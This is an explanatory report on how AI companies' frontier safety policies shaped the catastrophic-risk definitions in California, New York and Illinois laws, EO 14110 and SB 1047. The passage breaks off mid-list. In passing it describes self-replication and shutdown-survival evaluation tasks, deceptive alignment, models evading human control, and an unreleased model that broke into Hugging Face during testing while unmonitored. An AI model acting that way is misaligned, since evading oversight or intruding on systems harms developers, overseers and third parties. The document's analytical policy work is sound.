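# How company risk categories became the catastrophic-risk definitions of frontier AI laws

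## What a catastrophic-risk definition does in a frontier AI law

A frontier AI law places duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three American states have enacted one. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* covers. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January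 1, 2027. The European Union regulates many of the same companies through its AI Act and an accompanying code of practice.

Each state law centres on the term "catastrophic risk". The term covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade human control. Leading AI developers had organised their own safety policies around much the same dangers in 2023 and 2024. In the preamble to SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough.

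The weapons category is based on the idea of uplift, meaning how much more able a person is to do something harmful with a model than without it. For example, a chatbot provides uplift if it helps a novice past a step in making a toxin that the same novice could not get past with a textbook and a search engine. A model that repeats information available in any library provides little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

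### Which models and which companies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. "Leading edge" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators used the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. All three states set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that shape a model's behaviour.

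Compute is a reasonable stand-in, up to a point. The research group Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy for capability because training compute is linked to benchmark scores. After vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025. The report suggests that compute thresholds might be the "most attractive option" for policymakers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

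A fixed threshold becomes outdated, though. Epoch AI warns that more and more models will exceed it, and more efficient training methods can also produce models that fall below it but have dangerous capabilities. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models were below the threshold at the time, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

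Outsiders also struggle to tell which models qualify. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, counts three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 in Epoch AI's tracker as of May 2026. The tracker's compute figures are estimates, and the reports that state laws require need not include a model's actual compute. The EU presumes systemic risk from 10^25 operations, which covers both groups. The Center for Data Innovation compares these thresholds and criticises their technical basis.

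The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In the preamble to SB 53, legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million during negotiations, a change the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed among those that addressed opponents' concerns. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53's civil penalty for breaking these rules applies only to large developers.

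### Duties to write, publish and follow a plan

The core duty in all three laws is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. In this document, the company explains how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it secures the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) and how it responds to incidents. The company picks the thresholds and the safeguards. As Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, the California law specifies no standards or methods, but a company that has laid them out must follow them. Because the company chooses the commitments that the state enforces, a cautious legal department has a reason to promise little.

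This arrangement is usually called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes companies designing the risk management, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and government bodies checking their claims. The checking is limited so far. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, observed that nothing in California sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release. Illinois goes furthest towards outside scrutiny. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly independent audit from January 2028, but the auditor examines compliance with the act's own rules on frameworks and disclosures, so a company could pass with a weak plan if it follows that plan faithfully.

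The case for starting this way, given in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), is that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Newsom's administration now wants to go further, with recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state set baseline standards in place of the companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment.

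SB 53 penalizes companies for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and departures from their own frameworks, but contributing to a catastrophe is not in itself a violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* therefore overstates the effect of the catastrophic-risk standard when it describes it as creating "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate".

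Nearly every duty in these laws depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. A framework is defined as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The report that accompanies a large developer's new model must summarise its assessments of those risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state a summary of any such assessment concerning its internal use of models. If a harm falls outside the definition, most of the laws' duties, reporting requirements and penalties don't apply to it. The company may still study the harm and publish its findings, but it doesn't violate those provisions by ignoring it.

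Incident reporting is a partial exception. The state laws require reports of four kinds of "critical safety incidents", and two of them depend on catastrophic risk: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model's deception of its developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The other two, tampering with or theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count if they cause any death or bodily injury.

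The definition affects both which employees are protected as whistleblowers and what they can report. California and Illinois protect a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, who reports either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial public danger that stems from a catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed eligibility. A safety engineer who warns of a danger outside the definition, with no violation of the act to report, has to rely on other law, which in California means a general whistleblower statute that SB 53 leaves intact. The amended text of New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no whistleblower section.

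### The parts of a definition

A definition of this kind has up to five parts, and a small difference in any of them can change whether it covers a real case. One part is the severity threshold, the number of casualties or amount of damage that a harm must reach. The three states set it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage or losses above $1 billion, in a single incident. Legislators could have set it lower. CSIS notes that in the EU, serious harm to one person can qualify as a "serious incident".

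Listed pathways are the ways of causing harm that the definition names, such as help with a CBRN weapon. A definition that consists only of such a list covers disasters caused in one of those ways and excludes all others, however many people they kill.

The causal link ties the model and its developer to the harm. In the state laws, the model must do something specific, such as give "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, and the developer must "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage by working on, using or releasing the model. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". The statutes don't define any of these terms, so a court may have to define them.

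Exclusions remove cases that would otherwise qualify. The most important exclusion in the state laws covers information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (the statutes' term for a broadly trained general-purpose model). Together, this exclusion and the term "expert-level" are the closest these laws come to a test of uplift.

A residual clause extends the definition to unlisted harms of comparable gravity. The vetoed SB 1047 had such a clause, covering grave harm to public safety and security, but the three enacted laws do not.

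### One attack, with the facts changed

Suppose a man asks a large developer's frontier model how to make and disperse a nerve agent. The model helps him complete two steps at which he had failed, and he releases the agent in a railway station, seriously injuring sixty people.

The state laws clearly cover this case. A single incident harmed 60 people, which exceeds the threshold of 50. A nerve agent is a chemical weapon, and the model gave expert-level help with it. The model's contribution was material because the man had failed on his own, and a developer that tests its models for this misuse can hardly call the risk unforeseeable. No exclusion applies, provided nobody had published the missing steps in similar form. The developer had to cover this kind of risk in its framework and summarise its assessments when it released the model. After the attack, it must report a critical safety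 incident.

If the wind changed and the agent injured 45 people, the attack would not meet the severity threshold unless property losses passed $1 billion, and a fall in share prices does not count towards that sum. The duty to assess the risk in advance would still apply, because the definition covers the risk that a model would help with mass murder, and that risk was the same before the attack whichever way the wind blew. The duty to report the attack would probably not apply, because harm on the defined scale would not have occurred. Three releases in three cities, each injuring 20 people, would raise a different difficulty, because the statutes do not define "single incident".

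If the man instead uses the model's help to build a conventional bomb, and it again injures 60 people, no listed pathway applies. A conventional bomb is not a CBRN weapon, and the pathway for violent crime requires conduct by the model with no meaningful human oversight, which hardly fits a chatbot answering a bomber's questions. A residual clause would matter here, since a lawyer could argue that the bombing was a harm of comparable gravity.

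The causal link fails if the attacker is a trained chemist who uses the model to translate a supplier's invoice, because the model's help was not expert-level and made little difference. A wide range of attackers fall between the chemist and the novice. A model might save them a few weeks' work, and the word "materially" gives little guidance on whether that is enough.

If the novice's two missing steps appear in an old journal article, the public-information exclusion applies whether or not he would have found it. The exclusion depends on what is available to anybody, whereas uplift depends on what this particular man could have done without the model. A model that assembles fragments from twenty articles into a working procedure is a harder case, because each fragment is public but the procedure arguably is not public in "substantially similar form".

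The attack can also fall outside the laws even if it meets every part of the definition's test for harm. If training the model took 9 × 10^25 operations, it is not a frontier model, and its developer has no duty to report the attack. The California and Illinois laws only encourage a report, and New York's law doesn't encourage one.

### Harms outside the definition and harms outside the law

A harm that fails one of these tests may still fall under other law. Each of the three statutes has a clause that leaves existing duties, rights and remedies in place. The bomber faces criminal charges whether or not a chatbot helped him. His victims can try to sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful injury, and a company that misdescribes its product's safety may be liable under consumer law. Neither tort nor consumer law requires 50 casualties. Separate statutes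 cover particular harms, including those from companion chatbots and deepfakes.

Being covered by the definition would not have entitled the victims to money either. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right of action, which would let individuals sue over violations, and in California only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty. Victims of the nerve agent, like victims of the bomb, would have to rely on tort law. Another California law, SB 813, may affect such suits because it sets up voluntary audits by state-credentialed verifiers. According to Moses's summary, these audits are relevant to a developer's liability but don't settle it.

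The frontier laws required the developer to plan for nerve-agent attacks, publish a summary of its assessments and report the attack afterwards, so the victims have a written record to draw on. The laws did not require this for the bomb attack. Its victims may also win damages, but they would have to find out through litigation whether the developer had ever looked into the danger.

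## The risk categories in company safety policies of 2023 and 2024

Three companies set the pattern for developers' own lists of catastrophic dangers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. All three are frontier safety policies, which no law required at the time. In such a policy, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

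The policies share a basic design. The company picks a few dangers, works out which capabilities would let a model make each one much worse, and promises certain safeguards for any model that has them. The promises differ most on what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could go on developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* left more room, since the company would either put work on hold or adopt "additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

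### How large a catastrophe had to be

Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as the risk of "large-scale devastation" that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. Its examples were thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. In a footnote, the company excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" (presumably including mass unemployment, whatever its economic cost), which it called important but outside the document's scope.

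OpenAI used the same sum, hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gave no number for casualties, only "the severe harm or death of many individuals". In April 2025 it set that number at thousands of people dead or gravely injured. Google DeepMind gave no figure for either. It referred to "severe risks", and readers have to infer how severe from examples such as cyberattacks that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

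The two companies that gave figures set thresholds far above those in later laws. "Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, 200 times the $1 billion in the California, New York and Illinois statutes. "Thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000, whereas the statutes require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The dollar figures aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI counted economic damage, which would naturally include lost output and trade, while the states count damage to or loss of property. A cyberattack that closed a country's ports for a month, for example, could do vast economic damage, but it might be unclear how much of that was loss of property.

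The casualty figures also matter less in the policies than in the statutes. Companies don't test a model by counting casualties, so a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen crosses the company's threshold whether the likely attack would kill 60 people or 6,000. The companies' figures mainly affect which dangers get a category, and a high figure excludes those that tend to kill dozens of people, such as conventional bombs. In the statutes, the difference between 50 and 2,000 also affects incident reporting.

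Anthropic's causal test is stricter on paper than the states' "materially contribute" standard, because it covers only attacks that would not have happened without the model. It excludes an attack that would have succeeded anyway some weeks later. But Anthropic's description of a dangerous model was looser than its definition of a catastrophe, because it included models that merely lower the cost of an attack.

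### The capabilities that trigger action

The table gives the threshold at which each company promised to apply its first major additional safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is the third of its AI Safety Levels (ASL-3), OpenAI's is the "high" rating, and Google DeepMind's is a "critical capability level".

| Danger | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Access to the model substantially raises the risk of a deliberate catastrophe | Someone with basic training in the field can create a known threat, or an expert a new one | A non-expert can develop a known threat, or an expert a new one |
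| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Same test | Same test | Left to future versions |
| Cyberattacks | Same test | The model finds valuable flaws in well-defended systems and shows how to exploit them, without human help | The model fully automates attacks on poorly defended organisations, or an amateur can carry out severe attacks |
| Autonomy | The model passes half of a set of tasks that are simple steps towards copying itself | The model does open-ended research work that is a significant step towards improving itself | The model acquires resources and uses them to run more copies of itself |
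| Automated AI research | Suggested for a later level | Part of autonomy | The model greatly speeds up AI research, for example tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or automates it |
| Persuasion | None | The model is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | None |

All three policies cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomy. Two cover the whole of CBRN, and only OpenAI's covers persuasion.

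Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model at that level might give someone information about bioweapons that a search engine wouldn't, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model that reached ASL-3 through either misuse or autonomy would need all the ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI instead scored each category separately, from low to critical, reasoning that capabilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate.

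None of the three definitions includes a probability. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policy with government guidance, proposed that companies set their thresholds by the yearly chance of harm before safeguards. If a company chose 1 in 10,000 for ASL-4, its threshold for ASL-3 would be 100 times lower, at 1 in a million. Estimating such a chance is difficult for an event that has never happened, and the companies' capability thresholds don't require it.

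#### Measuring uplift

The weapons thresholds all depend on uplift, so each company needed a baseline to measure it against. Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks, but not with other companies' language models. It argued that including those could lead to a "race to the bottom", with each developer pointing to the others' dangerous models to excuse its own. The state laws' exclusion for public information disregards other developers' models in the same way.

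OpenAI's first version also compared models with textbooks and search engines, and in 2025 the company fixed the baseline at the tools available in 2021. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, a limited form of the excuse that Anthropic had tried to rule out. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

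Companies set thresholds for misuse before they had finished developing the tests. Anthropic was still working on its evaluations for bioweapons and acknowledged "disagreements about threat models", that is, about who might attack, how, and with what help. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels "speculative".

#### Measuring autonomy

Anthropic's test for autonomy was much more concrete. Its policy describes five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. One requires the model to build a worm that spreads a language-model agent across badly secured machines and keeps running after the evaluators shut down the machine it started on. Another requires it to set up a convincing copy of Anthropic's web service at a mistyped address and collect customers' access keys. The model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten tries, and it reaches the threshold if it passes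 half the tasks. Anthropic set the threshold low to leave a safety margin, and did not think a model at this level could survive for long outside the company's control.

The three companies meant different things by autonomy. Anthropic worried about models that behave "contrary to the intent of their designers or users", even if nobody means any harm. OpenAI's critical level covered a model that could copy itself out of the company's systems, survive on its own, or do AI research without human involvement. OpenAI thought such research could set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. Google DeepMind treated autonomy as a form of misuse, in which a bad actor exploits a model's ability to gather resources. It left "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act against people of their own accord, to future versions of its policy. Two of the three original policies therefore covered models that evade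 their developer's control, which is one of the pathways listed in today's state laws.

### Why the companies chose these dangers

Anthropic gave the plainest explanation, saying that it had focused on the sources of catastrophe that it thought most likely to arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. It did not claim that the list was complete. A drawback of the second criterion is that it excludes any danger that nobody knows how to test for, however severe.

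OpenAI went further and looked for the minimal set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to set off. If it had found that set, a short list would be enough, because even an unforeseen disaster would involve one of the four capabilities. Yet OpenAI also wrote that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Its reasons for the list were partly practical. It wanted a fairly compact set, and separate categories let it hire specialists for each field and tailor its safeguards.

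For each domain, Google DeepMind identified the main ways a model could cause harm and then the minimal set of capabilities it would need to do so. The company's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), refers to future risks "beyond those posed by present-day models". Anthropic made a similar distinction, leaving misinformation, bias and toxicity to its other safety work. The policies therefore cover only the part of each company's safety work that concerns extreme and mostly future events. Legislators who took their list of dangers from these policies would be working from that part.

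The tests available in 2023 also shaped the lists. ARC Evals, which later became the independent evaluator METR, already specialised in testing whether models could replicate themselves, and had worked with Anthropic on a model similar to Claude 2. Anthropic had also tested a similar model for biological risks. It wrote its commitments in the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals was developing, and designed its autonomy tasks with the group's advice. Google DeepMind thanked METR for its expertise. Self-replication is a less familiar danger than fraud or defamation, and the first policies probably included it largely because people already knew how to test for it.

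The influence of security agencies is harder to establish. CBRN is a term from defence and emergency planning, and Anthropic described its work on misuse as identifying threats "within a national security domain". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which explained the company's policy to the British government, gave the example of terrorists or state actors using a model to create bioweapons. It also credited emerging policy proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. OpenAI listed cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomous replication in a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, several weeks before it published its framework. This evidence shows that the companies wrote with governments in mind, but not that an agency chose the categories.

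#### Early reactions

Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, presented the framework as the start of a research programme. "We really need to have science," he said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). OpenAI also asked the public to suggest risks it had missed. It received hundreds of entries describing unusual but plausible risks and gave each of ten winners $25,000 in credits for its services, according to its *Frontier risk and preparedness*.

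Google DeepMind's narrower list met with some approval. *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* defended the focus on biology because biological attacks scale further and are probably easier for an AI to assist, but thought the company would eventually have to check for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks too. It also welcomed the separate category for AI research. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* counted seven critical capability levels across the four domains and criticized the result.

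### The White House and Seoul commitments

Governments encouraged the companies before and after they wrote these policies. In July 2023, seven developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, voluntarily agreed with the White House to test their models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the ability to control physical systems, and self-replication. They also agreed to test for societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

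Most of the later categories already appear in the White House commitments. Anthropic published its policy two months later and wrote that its ASL-2 measures for releasing models overlapped substantially with those commitments. The main difference is that the White House list includes bias and discrimination alongside weapons, whereas Anthropic's policy leaves bias and discrimination to other teams. Companies therefore began narrowing the categories to catastrophic risk in their own documents, before any legislature had taken up the subject in a frontier AI bill.

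Governments made a similar distinction that autumn. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had its own list of serious risks, and in November the countries at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain signed a declaration on frontier AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the declaration as naming misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity among the risks at the frontier. The declaration separately recognised AI's wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

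Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. The commitments did not list specific catastrophic dangers, so a company could in principle have written a framework about electoral manipulation or financial collapse. In effect, the signatories agreed to adopt the format that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already using. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that Google DeepMind had released its framework the week before the summit and planned to discuss it there.

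Companies then used their early policies as evidence that they were keeping their promises. In an update for the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described its preparedness team and risk scores, including the rule that it could keep developing a model only if that model was rated "high" or below after safeguards. Anthropic had hoped other companies would imitate its approach to governing risk, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes as "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

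### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the one category that set its list apart. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five criteria, partly informed by Meta's own framework, that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely:

- It must be possible to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI must be able to measure the capability.
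- The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost, with the tools of 2021.
- People must feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way of remedying it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its ban on using its products for political manipulation, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for state bills on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed. The last criterion looks hardest to meet, since propaganda usually works slowly and voters can change their minds. Severity is also a problem, because a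 stolen election has no death toll and no obvious financial cost.

OpenAI's original definition of catastrophe, from December 2023, also counted only economic damage and harm to people. Yet the company included persuasion as a risk category and described its critical level as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Persuasion fitted the definition poorly, and in 2025 OpenAI resolved the mismatch by removing the category. It could instead have widened the definition to include damage to democratic institutions.

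Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new version's clearer categories and greater emphasis on models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, and warned that its list of changes was incomplete.

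One of the downgrades shows how much testability matters. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a new, weaker class of "research categories", which it studies but does not routinely test for before release. It did so because the necessary expertise is classified, fissile material is hard to obtain, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting, not because it thought nuclear weapons had become less dangerous. It judged nuclear risks likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. The state laws kept all four kinds of CBRN weapon, so they require developers to consider a risk that they may not be able to test properly on their own.

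Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to the third version of its framework in September 2025. The level covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. OpenAI now covers manipulation again, but only in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance that uses the law's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor models after release. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

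### From autonomy to misalignment and automated research

The autonomy category has changed more than any other. It originally combined a model's abilities to act for long periods without help, to survive and copy itself, and to do AI research. A model might have any one of these abilities without the others, and they require different tests.

Anthropic was the first of the three companies to give more weight to automated AI research. By October 2024, Anthropic (2024) had made autonomous AI research and development, along with CBRN weapons, one of the capabilities that require stricter safeguards. OpenAI split its autonomy category in April 2025. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category but made long-range autonomy and self-replication research categories, because it judged that the accounts of how they would cause severe harm were not yet mature enough. It moved self-replication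 even though this had been one of the first dangers with a concrete test.

OpenAI defines its thresholds for self-improvement relative to its own staff and rate of progress. A model reaches the high threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One sign of the critical threshold would be a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), with that pace continuing for several months. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and dangers would then appear faster than its staff could identify them. A model can cross this threshold without causing any deaths or damage, so automated research fits awkwardly in a statute based on casualties and property damage. Some later proposals for changing the laws would give it a separate category.

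In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its framework to include deceptive alignment and methods for detecting it, a problem the company had left for later in 2024. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. In the 2024 version, the danger in an autonomous model came from the people who might misuse it. In the 2025 version, Google DeepMind also treated the model itself as a possible source of danger, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done from the start.

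### Revisions in 2026

Anthropic had reorganised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by April 2026. Most of the main sections of version 3.1 (2026) cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. The 2023 version was organised around safety levels, but the notes on those levels are now in an appendix.

That summer, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach its framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the company paused work on Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company strengthened its monitoring and security because of this evidence and a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. On September 1, OpenAI's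 *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The cybersecurity category worked roughly as intended for Astra, since a test result slowed the company down. The Hugging Face incident exposed a weakness in the same approach. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the platform during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring had not been running on the model because OpenAI had underestimated its capabilities. If safeguards depend on measured capabilities, a model that is more capable than its developer thinks gets too few of them. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness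 Framework. According to Constantin, most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

### How the frameworks compare

After Seoul, the format spread quickly. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The companies were free to choose other dangers, but most stayed close to the original ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found that they tended to focus on predefined categories such as CBRN and cyber offence. Manipulation remains the clearest exception among the three companies that started the practice.

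Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Low scores are not surprising, because the criteria come from industries with decades of experience, but a company could reach 54 percent by adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion. The study measures written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice than its score suggests.

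In the study, every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to keep looking for dangers to add to its list, and its public challenge was part of that effort. Sixteen months later, it tracked three categories, down from four.

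## The first government lists, in Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, the month after Anthropic published its safety policy and two months before OpenAI published its own. California's SB 1047 followed in February 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both listed dangers similar to those on the companies' lists, and much of SB 1047's wording reappears in the state laws enacted since.

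### The "dual-use foundation model"

The order's term for a potentially dangerous model was "dual-use foundation model". The definition, printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers versatile models with broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. Such a model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition gives three examples:

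- The model makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons.
- The model enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets.
- The model allows the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The words "such as by" introduce these examples, so a model that posed an equally serious risk in some other way could also qualify. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It also applies regardless of safeguards, so a model that refuses questions about nerve agents still qualifies if it could answer them well. In the think tank CNAS's annotated copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), Paul Scharre explained that this is because further training that costs a few hundred dollars can often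 remove a model's refusals. He called all three risks "somewhat speculative", though he thought the best models of the time showed early signs of the abilities involved.

Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing models that met the definition, or intended to. The companies had to describe their training plans, who held the models' weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events", and self-replication.

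In practice, compute determined who had to report. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A developer could therefore tell whether it had to report without assessing whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent. According to Scharre, officials chose 10^26 to cover future systems but not existing ones. He cited leaked figures that put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that amount. The three states later adopted the 10^26 threshold too.

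The order required companies only to provide information, so they didn't need approval to release a model. Scharre pointed out that the order left open what would happen if the government thought a company's safeguards were inadequate.

The opening section of Biden's order also named fraud, discrimination, disinformation and the displacement of workers as harms of irresponsible AI, but the examples in the definition include none of these. For fraud and bias, the order relied on existing consumer protection law and on new safeguards that agencies might adopt. Anthropic had made a similar distinction in its policy a month earlier.

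Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In June 2026 he signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but that it does not impose licensing or compulsory clearance.

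### SB 1047's definition of critical harm

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. It would have been the first American law to require developers of large-scale models to test them for safety, according to Fortune (2024). The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow a safety and security protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". This gave the definition more force than "catastrophic risk" has in SB 53, because a developer could have broken the law by releasing a dangerous model even if it had followed its own protocol. If a violation caused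 harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a later violation.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists four kinds of critical harm:

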